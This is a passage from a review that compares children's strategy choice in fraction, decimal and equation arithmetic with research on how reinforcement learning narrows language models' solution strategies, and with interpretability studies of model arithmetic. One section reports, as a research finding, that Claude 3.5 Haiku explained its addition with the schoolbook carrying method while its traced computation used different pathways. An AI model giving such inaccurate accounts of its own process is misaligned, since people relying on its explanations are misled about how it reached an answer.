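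The programs also make predictions about individual children. In *Individual differences in fraction arithmetic learning*, Braithwaite, Leib and colleagues (2019) varied FARRA's settings and found four patterns. Some simulated children mostly chose correctly, some used the addition procedure for nearly everything, some did the same with the multiplication procedure, and some switched among procedures within each operation. The researchers then found all four patterns in two datasets from real children.

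UMA produces these patterns too, but in the wrong proportions. For fractions, 61% of its simulated children switched among procedures, compared with 22% of real children, and 15% mostly chose correctly, compared with 31%. Braithwaite and Siegler could have adjusted the settings to fit the fraction data better, but they used the same settings for whole numbers, fractions and decimals, which makes the test harder but more convincing.

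The simulated children who multiplied across on nearly every problem had an average $d$ of only 0.18, so for most of them a wrong answer still strengthened the procedure that produced it. Braithwaite and Siegler suggest that a real child may learn this way because she doesn't understand why her answer was wrong or has given up on fractions. Nobody has measured $d$ in a child, so for now it describes the behaviour as much as it explains it.

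### Changing what people practise

If unbalanced practice causes the errors, balancing it should reduce them. In a simulation, Braithwaite, Pyke and Siegler tripled the number of FARRA's practice problems, included every type equally often and chose better settings. FARRA's accuracy rose from 52% to 80%. Because they made all three changes together, the result doesn't show how much balancing the problem types contributed.

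In *Rebalancing Fraction Arithmetic Practice*, Oppenzato ran an experiment with 127 sixth and seventh graders. One group practised on a typical textbook mixture of problems, another on equal numbers of each type, and a third mostly on types that textbooks neglect. The third group improved more than the textbook group at multiplying fractions with equal denominators and made fewer strategy errors on those problems. But it improved less at adding fractions with unequal denominators, which textbooks include more often. Gains on one type of problem often came with losses on another, as one would expect if procedures compete and practice time is limited.

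One of Oppenzato's results is harder to explain by practice on particular types of problem. The group given equal numbers of each type improved more than the textbook group at multiplying a whole number by a fraction, although no group had practised this. Perhaps the balanced mixture taught the children to look at the operation sign, because they could no longer tell from the numbers which strategy to use.

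Practice can narrow people's choices even when they could easily find a better method. Abraham Luchins showed this in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. In one, the solver must measure out 100 units using jars that hold 21, 127 and 3. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. Luchins gave people several puzzles that could be solved this way, then one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The practised method works again (49−23−3−3), but so does the shorter 23−3. Most people who had done the earlier puzzles used the long method, while people who started with the later one nearly always saw the short one. Some of the practised solvers then got stuck on a puzzle with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, where only the short method works.

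In Luchins's second puzzle, habit led only to some extra pouring, but similar habits produce wrong answers on equations like those in Alibali's experiments. Adding up all the numbers is right on 7+4+5+7 = __, but McNeil and Alibali found that children also do it on 7+4+5 = __+7. McNeil later found that 9-year-olds made such errors more often than 7-year-olds, and suggested that the older children had had more practice at adding all the numbers. Textbooks do little to discourage this habit. In four middle-school textbooks that McNeil and colleagues analysed, only 5% of problems had an operation on both sides of the equal sign.

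In 2015, McNeil, Fyfe and Dunwiddie randomly assigned second graders to an ordinary workbook or to one with the same number of problems in more varied forms, such as __ = 4+3. Siegler and colleagues report that the children with the varied workbook understood equations better, immediately and five to six months later. Some of the problems in the varied workbook replaced the equal sign with the words "is the same amount as", so part of the benefit may have come from explaining the sign rather than from variety.

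The order of practice problems may matter as well as the mixture. Textbooks usually put problems of one kind together, so a child can finish a page without deciding which procedure to use. The children in Siegler and Stern's blocked group practiced in a similar way, and they then overused their shortcut. Braithwaite, Sprague and Siegler recommend mixing the types, citing experiments in which this improved learning in algebra and geometry. They expect it would also help with decimals.

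### Are some problems just harder?

It is often hard to tell whether children do badly on rare problems because the problems are rare or only because they are difficult. Dividing fractions, for instance, takes an extra step, and American textbooks also contain fewer division problems than multiplication problems.

Difficulty clearly matters. The textbook series that Braithwaite and Siegler used has 130 addition and subtraction problems with unequal denominators and 82 with equal ones, but both UMA and real children do better with equal denominators, which don't require finding a common one. Textbooks also contain more decimal multiplication than decimal addition, but the 92 children got only 49% of the multiplication problems right, compared with 79% of the addition problems.

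Braithwaite and Siegler think that difficulty can't explain the results for multiplying fractions, because the correct procedure is the same whether or not the denominators are equal. This is a good argument, but it covers only the correct procedure, and the wrong one is easier to use when the denominators are equal. To apply the addition procedure to 3/5×1/4, a child must first convert both fractions to twentieths. On 3/5×4/5, she can multiply 3 by 4 and write the 5 underneath. A child might also think of the fifths as a unit, so that three fifths times four fifths makes twelve fifths. Either way, equal denominators could make the error more likely even if textbooks were balanced.

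The decimal results have a similar weakness. To add 0.415 and 52, a child has to know where the decimal point in 52 would go, while in a problem with two decimals she can see both points. Matching the problems on the number of single-digit sums doesn't remove this difference. But this difference can't explain why a whole number helps in multiplication, and the practice account explains that result better.

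Oppenzato's experiment is important because it changed the practice and kept the problems the same. It shows that practice on rare types reduces errors on them, but it doesn't show that a lack of such practice caused the errors. Comparing children whose textbooks have different imbalances would test that more directly. On present evidence, both practice and difficulty contribute to the errors, and nobody has a good estimate of how much each contributes.

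### Does understanding block bad strategies?

Siegler and colleagues argue that unbalanced practice is so harmful because most children don't understand fraction arithmetic well enough to notice an absurd result. They point out that children almost never say that 3×5 is 3, but often say that 3/5×1/5 is 3/5. In their view, children have a goal sketch for whole numbers that rejects bad strategies, like the filter in SCADS, but none for fractions.

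Many children accept absurd answers. On a national test in 1978, American eighth graders had to choose whether 12/13+7/8 was closest to 1, 2, 19 or 21. Both fractions are nearly 1, so the answer is 2. Only 24% chose it, and most of the others chose 19 or 21. When researchers gave eighth graders the same question in 2014, 27% got it right.

However, children's answers in whole-number arithmetic may look sensible even without a filter. UMA has no understanding of arithmetic, yet 89% of its wrong answers to single-digit additions were within 3 of the right one. It adds whole numbers by counting or by retrieving earlier answers, and a miscount usually gives an answer close to the right one, whereas a slightly wrong procedure for fractions can give an answer far from it. This weakens the argument from the kinds of errors that children make, but it doesn't explain why children avoid bad strategies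 when they discover new ways of adding, because UMA doesn't invent strategies.

Children pick wrong strategies on whole-number problems too. They sometimes say that 4×8 is 12, which is the answer to 4+8, and they make errors on equations like 7+4+5 = __+7.

The decimal study suggests another possibility, that children have the relevant understanding but don't use it when they calculate. After the 12 problems, Braithwaite, Sprague and Siegler asked the children to explain solutions and to say why an incorrect one was wrong. In these explanations, 49% of the children showed some conceptual knowledge, such as a sense of how large the answer should be, but showed none while calculating. One child worked out 2.4×1.2 as 28.8 but later rejected 158.1 as the answer to 5.1×3.1, because 5 times 3 is 15.

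The researchers counted only what children said or wrote, and they gave credit even for faulty reasoning, so they may have credited some children who understood little and missed others who checked their answers silently. Still, a child who can spot an absurd answer in someone else's work already has some grasp of the principle and needs a reason to apply it to her own. Children who more often showed doubt while calculating, for example by crossing out their work, also drew on concepts more often. That could be a problem for the children who most need to check, since they may feel no doubt when they use a well-practised wrong procedure.

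## Sampling studies of strategy variety after reinforcement learning

A language model doesn't tire or remember its earlier answers between attempts, so researchers can give it the same problem hundreds of times and count how many strategies it uses. By sampling the model before and after reinforcement learning, they can also see which strategies it still uses after training.

### The pass@k dispute

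In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared base models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with RLVR-trained versions of them. The trained models did better with a single attempt at each mathematics problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to use solution paths it already has, but doesn't give it new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, did add new ones.

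One objection is that some of the base models' successes may be lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and concludes that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning. But luck doesn't seem to explain the results that Yue and colleagues checked by hand. They read the successful attempts at the hardest problems each model could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23.

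Most of this dispute is about how many problems a model can solve, which is a poor guide to how many strategies it has. In *EliteReplay*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) trained models to write database queries and classified each correct query by its structure; one might join two tables, while another filters through a nested query. Two of the models solved almost the same share of problems in 128 attempts (73.7% and 74.8%), but the first used 6.2 different correct strategies per problem and the second used 9.1. The first was trained with one of four existing methods, all of which kept only 34% to 39% of the base model's correct strategies.

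### Counting every solution

Nobody knows how many correct strategies exist for a database query. Zhou and Li (August 2026) avoided this problem by using the number puzzle Countdown. Their solver program lists every solution to each puzzle, treating 4×7 and 7×4 as the same. Coverage is the share of these solutions that a model finds in a fixed number of attempts.

They trained a model with 3 billion parameters using PPO, saved it every 25 steps, and sampled 320 attempts at each of 150 puzzles:

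| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 41.6% | 18.9% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 75 | 12.9% | 54.3% | 28.3% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

From step 50 to step 275, the model became much more accurate on a single attempt but lost two thirds of its coverage. (Zhou and Li write that pass@1 rose more than fiftyfold between these steps. Their figures give a rise of between five and six times, and fiftyfold fits the rise from step 25.)

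Before that, coverage had more than tripled. Fewer than 3% of the base model's responses were in a valid format, so part of the early rise came from the model learning to write answers that the checker can read. The choice of starting point matters because the final model had lost most of the variety it had at step 50 but was no less varied than the base model. It also solved more puzzles than the base model in 256 attempts.

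Format remained a problem later in training. At step 275, only 29% of responses contained a readable answer. The model could no longer solve 33 puzzles that it had solved at step 50, and none of its responses to these contained a readable answer. The tests limited each response to 256 tokens, while training had allowed 1,024, so some responses may have been cut off before the model gave its answer.

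Two other results are therefore more convincing. On the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both steps, pass@1 rose from 11.7% to 73.7%, while coverage fell from 56.4% to 28.6%. The model still solved these puzzles, but in fewer ways. Zhou and Li also tested a publicly released series of models trained with GRPO, this time allowing 1,024 tokens. More than 90% of those responses had a valid format at both the start and end of training. Pass@1 rose from 12.1% to 42.9%, and coverage fell from 46.7% to 26.8%.

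### Starting a path and finishing it

A model could lose a solution by no longer starting on it, or by starting and then making mistakes. To separate these, Zhou and Li group solutions into families by their first number and operation, so that 4×7+5−9 and 4×9−5−7 both belong to the family "4×". For a family $b$ and puzzle $x$,

$$P(\text{solve through } b \mid x) = P(\text{start with } b \mid x) \times P(\text{finish correctly} \mid x, b)$$

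They call the first factor access and the second execution. A model that starts with "4×" on 2% of attempts and then finishes correctly half the time solves the puzzle that way on 1% of attempts. A model that starts that way often but nearly always fails could have almost the same success rate.

To measure execution, Zhou and Li wrote the first move for the model, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let it continue. This resembles the no-choice condition in the experiments with children. At step 275, the model completed a solution in the chosen family on 1.8% of attempts without the first move and on 21.2% with it. Some improvement was inevitable because a model that has started in a family is more likely to finish there, but picking the remaining moves at random would have reached the target only about 7% of the time.

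With the first move supplied, completion was 11.3% at step 50, so execution improved while variety fell. The GRPO series also rose, from 13.1% to 18.8%.

The loss was also concentrated at the start of the solutions. Zhou and Li took correct solutions written by their solver and measured the probability the model assigned to each token at training steps 25 and 275. Tokens before the first operation became about 90 times less likely on average, while later tokens became about 1.3 times less likely.

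Training stopped the model from starting some strategies that it could still use well, but it could barely use many of the others it never started, even with help. In 320 attempts at step 275, the model never started 28 families that it had used at step 50. When Zhou and Li supplied the first move, it completed 52.9% of them, about as many as at step 50. In a broader set of 276 families that the late model never started, it completed only 8.7%.

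In the psychologists' terms, the model's efficiency improved while its frequencies became uneven. It is harder to say whether its repertoire shrank, because a family that doesn't appear in 320 attempts could still have a probability of nearly 1%. Zhou and Li's larger samples suggest that most of the missing families are much rarer than that. Of 337 families missing from one set of 512 attempts, 336 were also missing from a second set.

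### Attempts to restore the lost variety

If the model can still follow many of these paths, perhaps it only needs a reason to start them. Zhou and Li tried several changes to the model from step 275, using 64 attempts at each of 100 puzzles:

| Change | pass@1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Ask for a different valid method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Force a different first operation | 28.6% | 10.4% |
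| Make sampling more random | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Average some late layers with those from step 50 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Take half the attempts from the step-50 model | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Asking the model for another method hardly helped, whereas the Flemish sixth graders in the subtraction study often solved subtractions by adding up after they saw the method demonstrated. But the model was small and trained on a single kind of puzzle, so it may also have become worse at following instructions. A larger general-purpose model might respond better.

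The most useful change that didn't reduce accuracy was averaging the parameters in layers 20 to 28 with their earlier values. This raised coverage by 37% in relative terms, but coverage remained well below the step-50 level, and the method requires a saved copy of the earlier model. Zhou and Li could increase coverage without that copy by spreading attempts evenly over the possible first moves, but they needed the solver to list those moves, and most problems outside Countdown have no such solver.

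### Larger models and other training pipelines

On ordinary mathematics problems, Zhou and Li couldn't list every solution, so they looked at the first calculation in each attempt and measured its entropy. Here they used natural logarithms, so an even split between two first calculations gives 0.69. The figures are averages over six benchmarks:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Entropy of first calculation |
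|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 37.9% | 75.4% | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after RLVR | 51.0% | 76.0% | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 37.7% | 77.4% | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, after RLVR | 54.6% | 77.4% | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3 7B, after supervised training | 44.7% | 78.1% | 1.19 |
| OLMo-3 7B, after preference training | 50.8% | 78.4% | 1.27 |
| OLMo-3 7B, after RLVR | 61.3% | 82.8% | 1.14 |

After RLVR, both Qwen models began their solutions in less varied ways, although pass@64 stayed about the same. In one problem, Henry meant to bake twice as many cookies as last year. He baked 15 more than that, dropped 5 and had 110 left. The question is how many he baked last year. One can work backwards (add 5 to 110, subtract 15, then divide by 2) or set up an equation. The 7B base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct attempts. After RLVR, it never did so in 64 attempts, 53 of which used the same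 equation.

OLMo-3 lost much less variety than Qwen2.5. Its developers trained it first on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and then with RLVR. This order may have preserved variety, but the two models also differ in their original training data and in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

Zhou and Li ran a more controlled test on Countdown. They trained versions of the GRPO series' starting model on one, two, four or eight worked solutions per puzzle. Coverage rose with the number of solutions, from 47.1% with one to 76.6% with eight. The four-solution version had a lower pass@1 than the last GRPO model (33.3% against 42.9%) but much higher coverage (70.9% against 26.8%). When they continued training the four-solution version with GRPO, the entropy of its responses fell very low. They don't report its coverage after GRPO, but the extra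 variety probably didn't last.

The newest commercial models also give very similar answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on problems with many correct solutions. The models were right 99.1% of the time, but two correct answers to the same problem differed only 23% of the time, compared with 57% for the most varied small model, which was right far less often. One task was to colour the points of a graph so that connected points had different colours. In eight attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol produced an average of 1.16 different colourings, all correct.

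However, a different colouring isn't necessarily a different strategy, since a solver could follow the same procedure from a different starting point. D'Aliberti and colleagues also couldn't sample the commercial models as they were before reinforcement learning, so their experiments on an open model are better evidence about the effect of this training. They trained the open model with three RLVR algorithms on five kinds of task, and the variety of its correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 combinations.

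### Why rarely used strategies fade

RLVR rewards every correct answer equally, so it may seem strange that training would favour one correct strategy over another. The explanation is in the size of the updates. Zhou and Li give a simplified formula in which the model has an adjustable score $u_b$ for each way of starting. If the model starts with $b$ on a share $q_b$ of attempts and then succeeds with probability $\mu_b$, the average push on its score is

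$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial u_b} = q_b\,(\mu_b - \bar{\mu})$$

where $\bar{\mu}$ is the model's overall success rate. Because of the factor $q_b$, a strategy gets a smaller push if the model uses it less, even when it works just as well.

Suppose a model uses strategy A on 30% of attempts and strategy B on 10%, and both always give the right answer. The other 60% of attempts fail. The overall success rate is 0.4, so the push on A is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the push on B is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Following the formula in very small steps gives these shares:

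| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Later | 79% | 10% | 11% |
| Later still | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| Near the end | 97% | 3% | under 1% |

At first, both strategies become more common as failures become rarer. Once few failures are left, A continues to become more common while B becomes less common, although B has never led to a wrong answer.

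Real training uses a limited number of rollouts, so chance matters too. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated two groups of equally rewarded responses. Even when the groups started with equal probabilities, random differences in sampling made those probabilities diverge, usually more so with fewer rollouts per step. In 92.4% of 900 runs, including some that started with unequal probabilities, one group became so rare that it would appear less than once per step on average. The rare group recovered within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those runs.

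A better strategy can also disappear before training reinforces it. If a strategy works 80% of the time but the model uses it on only 1% of attempts, about 12% of groups of 16 rollouts will contain a success from it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts from a similar argument that pass@k will fall mainly on problems that the base model solves only occasionally. The common strategy still solves easy problems, and pass@k cannot fall on problems that the base model never solves.

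### Too much training on solved problems

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k often falls but dispute what this says about learning. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in eight, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is already

$$1 - (7/8)^{256} \approx 1$$

More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still make the model's solutions less varied. Since a typical training step uses only 8 or 16 rollouts per problem, most updates come from problems that the model can already solve in this sense. (A single success in eight doesn't prove that the true rate is 1 in 8. But even at 1 in 100, pass@256 would be 92%.)

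In their own training run, pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed on all 256 attempts became solvable, but more problems that it had solved became unsolvable, so pass@256 can fall even when the model gains the ability to solve some new problems.

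Some of those gains may be luck, because 256 attempts will miss a problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 about three quarters of the time. Yuan and colleagues ran a second experiment whose result is harder to dismiss. They updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, penalising the failed attempts, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They then developed a method that concentrates training on such problems. It matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks they tried, though GRPO still had a better pass@1 on most of them. Just stopping training earlier also preserved much of the pass@256 that the model would otherwise have lost.

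Changing how the model is updated can also help. Evolution strategies make many slightly altered copies of a model, score each copy's answers, and move the model towards the alterations that scored well. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with GRPO using the same kind of reward. After training on GSM8K, the GRPO models were below their base models on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. The models trained with evolution strategies did better than the base models on average, although they gained less on pass@1. So rewarding only correctness doesn't always narrow a model, at least by these measures. Ba and colleagues didn't count the strategies their models used to solve problems, so the models may have solved more problems without solving each one in more ways.

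### Practising old solutions again

Several groups have tried to protect rare strategies through replay, continuing to train the model on stored examples of correct solutions. With replay, the amount of practice a strategy gets doesn't depend on how often the model chooses it. Oppenzato did something similar for children by giving them more of the fraction problems that textbooks rarely include.

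Li and colleagues store varied solutions from the base model and replay one only when it has become less likely than it was before training. In their smaller model, average pass@8 over six benchmarks was 46.9%, compared with 45.4% for plain GRPO, and pass@1 was almost the same. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each solution that the model finds during training and replay these examples equally often. This improved both accuracy and variety in models of three sizes.

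Moussa and colleagues search for unusual solutions before training starts by asking the base model to try particular approaches. Their trained model kept 62% of the base model's strategies, compared with 34% to 39% for the other methods. They also tested it on ambiguous questions, such as whether "employees of a department" includes former ones. In 128 attempts, it covered both readings on 27.0% of questions, compared with 14.2% for the best of the other methods. The base model covered both on 37.0%, so their replay method reduced the loss but didn't prevent it.

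### Can reinforcement learning add strategies?

Replay can only preserve solutions already found. Other experiments suggest that RLVR can also produce new ones, mainly by combining skills the model already has. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues (not the team that studied overtraining) in which a model first learned functions such as $f$ and $g$ separately, without seeing the combination $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then helped it learn to combine them and use that skill in new settings. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could build such combinations if the model had the component skills, and otherwise only amplified what the model could already do.

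Practising operations separately may not be enough for a model to learn to combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models that practised single insertions or single deletions improved little, if at all, on tasks that mixed the two, whereas models that practised the mixed tasks did improve, apparently because they had learned to switch between the operations.

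Even Countdown provides evidence of this. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that trained models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on and build expressions with unfamiliar structures. This is compatible with Zhou and Li's results, because a model can learn to solve new puzzles by recombining familiar steps while using fewer solutions for each puzzle. Children also discovered the min strategy partly by rearranging and shortening steps they already knew.

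The results also depend on when in training the measurements are taken. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that in a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 continued to rise. Zhou and Li's small model also gained coverage at first. *Ring-Zero* attributes the early rise to the discovery of dormant reasoning patterns, though some of it could again come from the base model learning to format its output better.

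A model that never solves a problem has no correct rollout to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore argues for a curriculum that leads up to the problems the model cannot solve at first. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), studies often seem to conflict because their base models differed in how well they suited the task before training. This would explain why some studies find that RLVR adds abilities and others find that it only sharpens existing ones.

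### RLVR and children's choice rules

RLVR and Siegler's programs all make successful strategies more likely, but they differ in whether a strategy gains more strength from being used more often. In SCADS, Shrager and Siegler's 1998 program, a strategy's strength depends on how fast and accurate it has been. If two strategies are always right and equally fast, the program will eventually choose them equally often, even if it has used one 30 times and the other 10. UMA, the simulation of fraction errors, adds to a rule's weight every time the rule gives a right answer, so a rule that was right all 30 times it was used would have three times the weight of one that was right all 10 times. The policy gradient resembles UMA, since A got three times as large a push as B in the example above because the model had used it three times as often.

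SCADS also chooses strategies in proportion to their strength, so a strategy 80% as strong as its only rival would still be chosen 44% of the time. Under RLVR, a strategy that succeeds 80% as often as its rival will be used less and less, because the update reinforces whatever raises the average reward.

The program has a separate record for each strategy on each problem, in addition to its overall record, but a language model does not. Its choices can depend on the problem, but every update changes parameters that it also uses for other problems. One would therefore expect it to overuse strategies that suit most of its training problems. Zhou and Li's model may have done this. At comparable points just before an operation, the probability of division fell from 9.4% to 2.5% between steps 50 and 275, and the probability of multiplication fell from 0.6% to 0.1%. Addition stayed at about 81%,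 and subtraction rose. However, addition and subtraction may have been the better choices at those points.

Plain RLVR does not penalise time, so its reward would not favour the min strategy over counting from one. The strategy that survives may then be the one that happened to be common early in training, and different models could end up with different strategies for the same problem. Two studies give some support for this. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that combining two models' answers covered more solutions than either model did alone, and Moussa and colleagues found that training sometimes settled on an approach the base model had rarely used.

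Plain RLVR has no counterpart to the novelty points that get SCADS to try a new strategy before that strategy has a record. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds something similar. It compares the probability the model assigns to each token with the probability it would assign if it were given a correct solution. When an attempt succeeds, tokens that would have been less likely with the solution get extra credit. On the 2024 AIME problems, one model trained this way had a pass@16 of 63.3%, compared with 40.0% after GRPO. But the tokens that tend to get extra credit include "wait" and "another", so the method may partly encourage a style of reasoning rather than new solution paths. The extra credit also comes only after a success, so unlike novelty points, it can't help a strategy that the model never tries.

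Problems like 2+23 got children to use the min strategy much more often after they had discovered it. The differences above suggest that such problems should work on a model only while it still occasionally samples the neglected strategy. If the strategy appears on 5% of attempts, 56% of groups of 16 rollouts will include it, and training can reinforce it when the usual method fails. If it appears on 0.1%, fewer than 2% of groups will. Researchers could test this by training the models from steps 50 and 275 on the same new puzzles, each solvable only through a family that the later model has almost stopped using. The earlier model should learn them much faster, even though the later one is better at arithmetic.

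## Internal measurements of which strategy a model uses

The sampling studies identified a model's strategy from the calculations it wrote down. Like a child's verbal report, that text could be wrong. Siegler checked children's reports against their solution times. Researchers can check a model's text more directly by recording the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, changing some of them and seeing whether the answer changes.

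### How a Claude model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel pathways, one that estimates the sum as near 92 and another that uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two pathways together give the right answer, and the estimate only has to be accurate to within about 5.

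When the researchers asked for the sum in one word and then asked how the model had got it, the model described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, add the tens. But tracing the 95 in this conversation turned up the same two pathways as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it without written steps. (The children who used the inversion shortcut before they could report it also described the schoolbook method.)

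The model gave this explanation after it had answered. If it had written out the carrying first, the text could have been part of the calculation.

### What the tracing leaves out

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the parts of Claude that process each token separately. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes this "replacement model", which has 30 million features. Only a few are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "the sum ends in 5". For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features influenced which, removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand.

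The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed features in Claude itself. In one test, Claude had to complete the publication year of volume 36 of a journal, which meant adding 36 to 1959. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if that feature supplies the last digit.

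The method doesn't explain what determines which earlier tokens Claude draws on, because it copies that part from the original model. It also adds uninterpretable correction terms wherever its replacement model differs from the original. Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. The study is good evidence that Claude can add in this way, but it doesn't show how often Claude does so. According to Anthropic, tracing a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human effort, so nobody could trace a reasoning model's full response this way.

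### A bag of heuristics

Experiments on other models also found many partial rules instead of one procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four open models, mainly Llama3-8B, as they completed prompts such as "226−68=". About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to account for most of the model's performance. Each neuron tends to respond to a simple pattern, such as a subtraction result between 150 and 180, and many directly raise the probability of every answer that fits their pattern.

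No single rule picks out the answer, but their contributions add up. In this example, only the first rule is real, and the equal weights are a simplification:

| Rule | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable rule. They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems that the rule covers, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it usually fell less on other problems. When the model got a problem wrong with no neurons switched off, it still had enough matching neurons, but they contributed slightly less to the right answer. In the psychologists' terms, this looks more like an execution error than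 a selection error.

The researchers based the list of rules on patterns people can recognise, so they may have missed others. Llama3-8B also encodes 226 as a single token, and a model that splits numbers into digits might be more likely to learn something like carrying.

The Qwen models read numbers digit by digit, and their mistakes also suggest partial rules. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small models 16,991 multiplication problems to answer without any working. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When the tens digit was wrong, it still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. The model may work out rough size, parity and the exact digit partly separately, but errors alone can't confirm this. The Llama and Gemma models in the study didn't preserve parity at all, so different models may use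 different rules.

A model's success can also depend on how a problem is written. Llama-3-8B solved 97% of a set of multiplications when they appeared as Python code, 75% in ordinary symbols and 65% as word problems. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that the model used a common core of neurons for all three formats. When the model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, they copied these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the multiplications.

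They conclude that the model uses the same machinery each time and that its failures come from the state it is in. However, many of these neurons promote the answer directly, so copying their activity may mostly insert the right answer, regardless of what went wrong earlier. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons followed exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats.

### When the text does the calculating

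All these experiments concern answers that a model gives at once. A reasoning model writes first, and can use what it has written. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven models a sequence of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. They measured how much each position in the sequence affected the answer by fitting

$$y_t = b + \sum_i w_i x_{ti} + \varepsilon_t$$

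Here $y_t$ measures how strongly the model favours the first target letter on trial $t$, and $x_{ti}$ is +1 if that letter appeared at position $i$, −1 if the other target did, and 0 otherwise. The constant $b$ is any general bias towards one letter, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the residual. A solver that counts correctly gives every position the same weight $w_i$.

Direct answers depended mostly on the last few letters and were little better than guesses. When the models reasoned in writing first, all the letters had almost equal weight in the answer. In the responses that Xue and colleagues examined, the models went through the letters again and wrote down intermediate counts, and part of the attention at the final answer went to those counts. They examined only a few responses closely, and a model doesn't always use what it attends to. Still, the models seem to do the counting in the written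 text in this task, and a researcher who read it would identify the strategy correctly.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the schoolbook method in OLMo-3 7B. Dalton trained probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity. The probes detected carries about equally well before preference training and after RLVR. But in 64 tests, swapping activity between problems with opposite carries never changed the answer in the way carrying predicts. A more elaborate swap worked in 12.5% of tests at best. The model may therefore not calculate with the carries that probes detect, although the swaps could also have targeted the wrong place.

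The written carries had a clearer effect. Dalton blocked the RLVR model's access to pairs of sentences in which it worked out a carry and then used it. This changed the corresponding digit more often than blocking random pairs did, though it also affected other digits. Blocking only the second sentence made little difference, perhaps because the model could still get the carry from the first sentence.

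Dalton also gave reasoning written by each version of the model to the other versions. All of them did better with the RLVR version's text, and all did about equally well with the same text. RLVR seems to have improved what the model writes more than how it uses what it reads.

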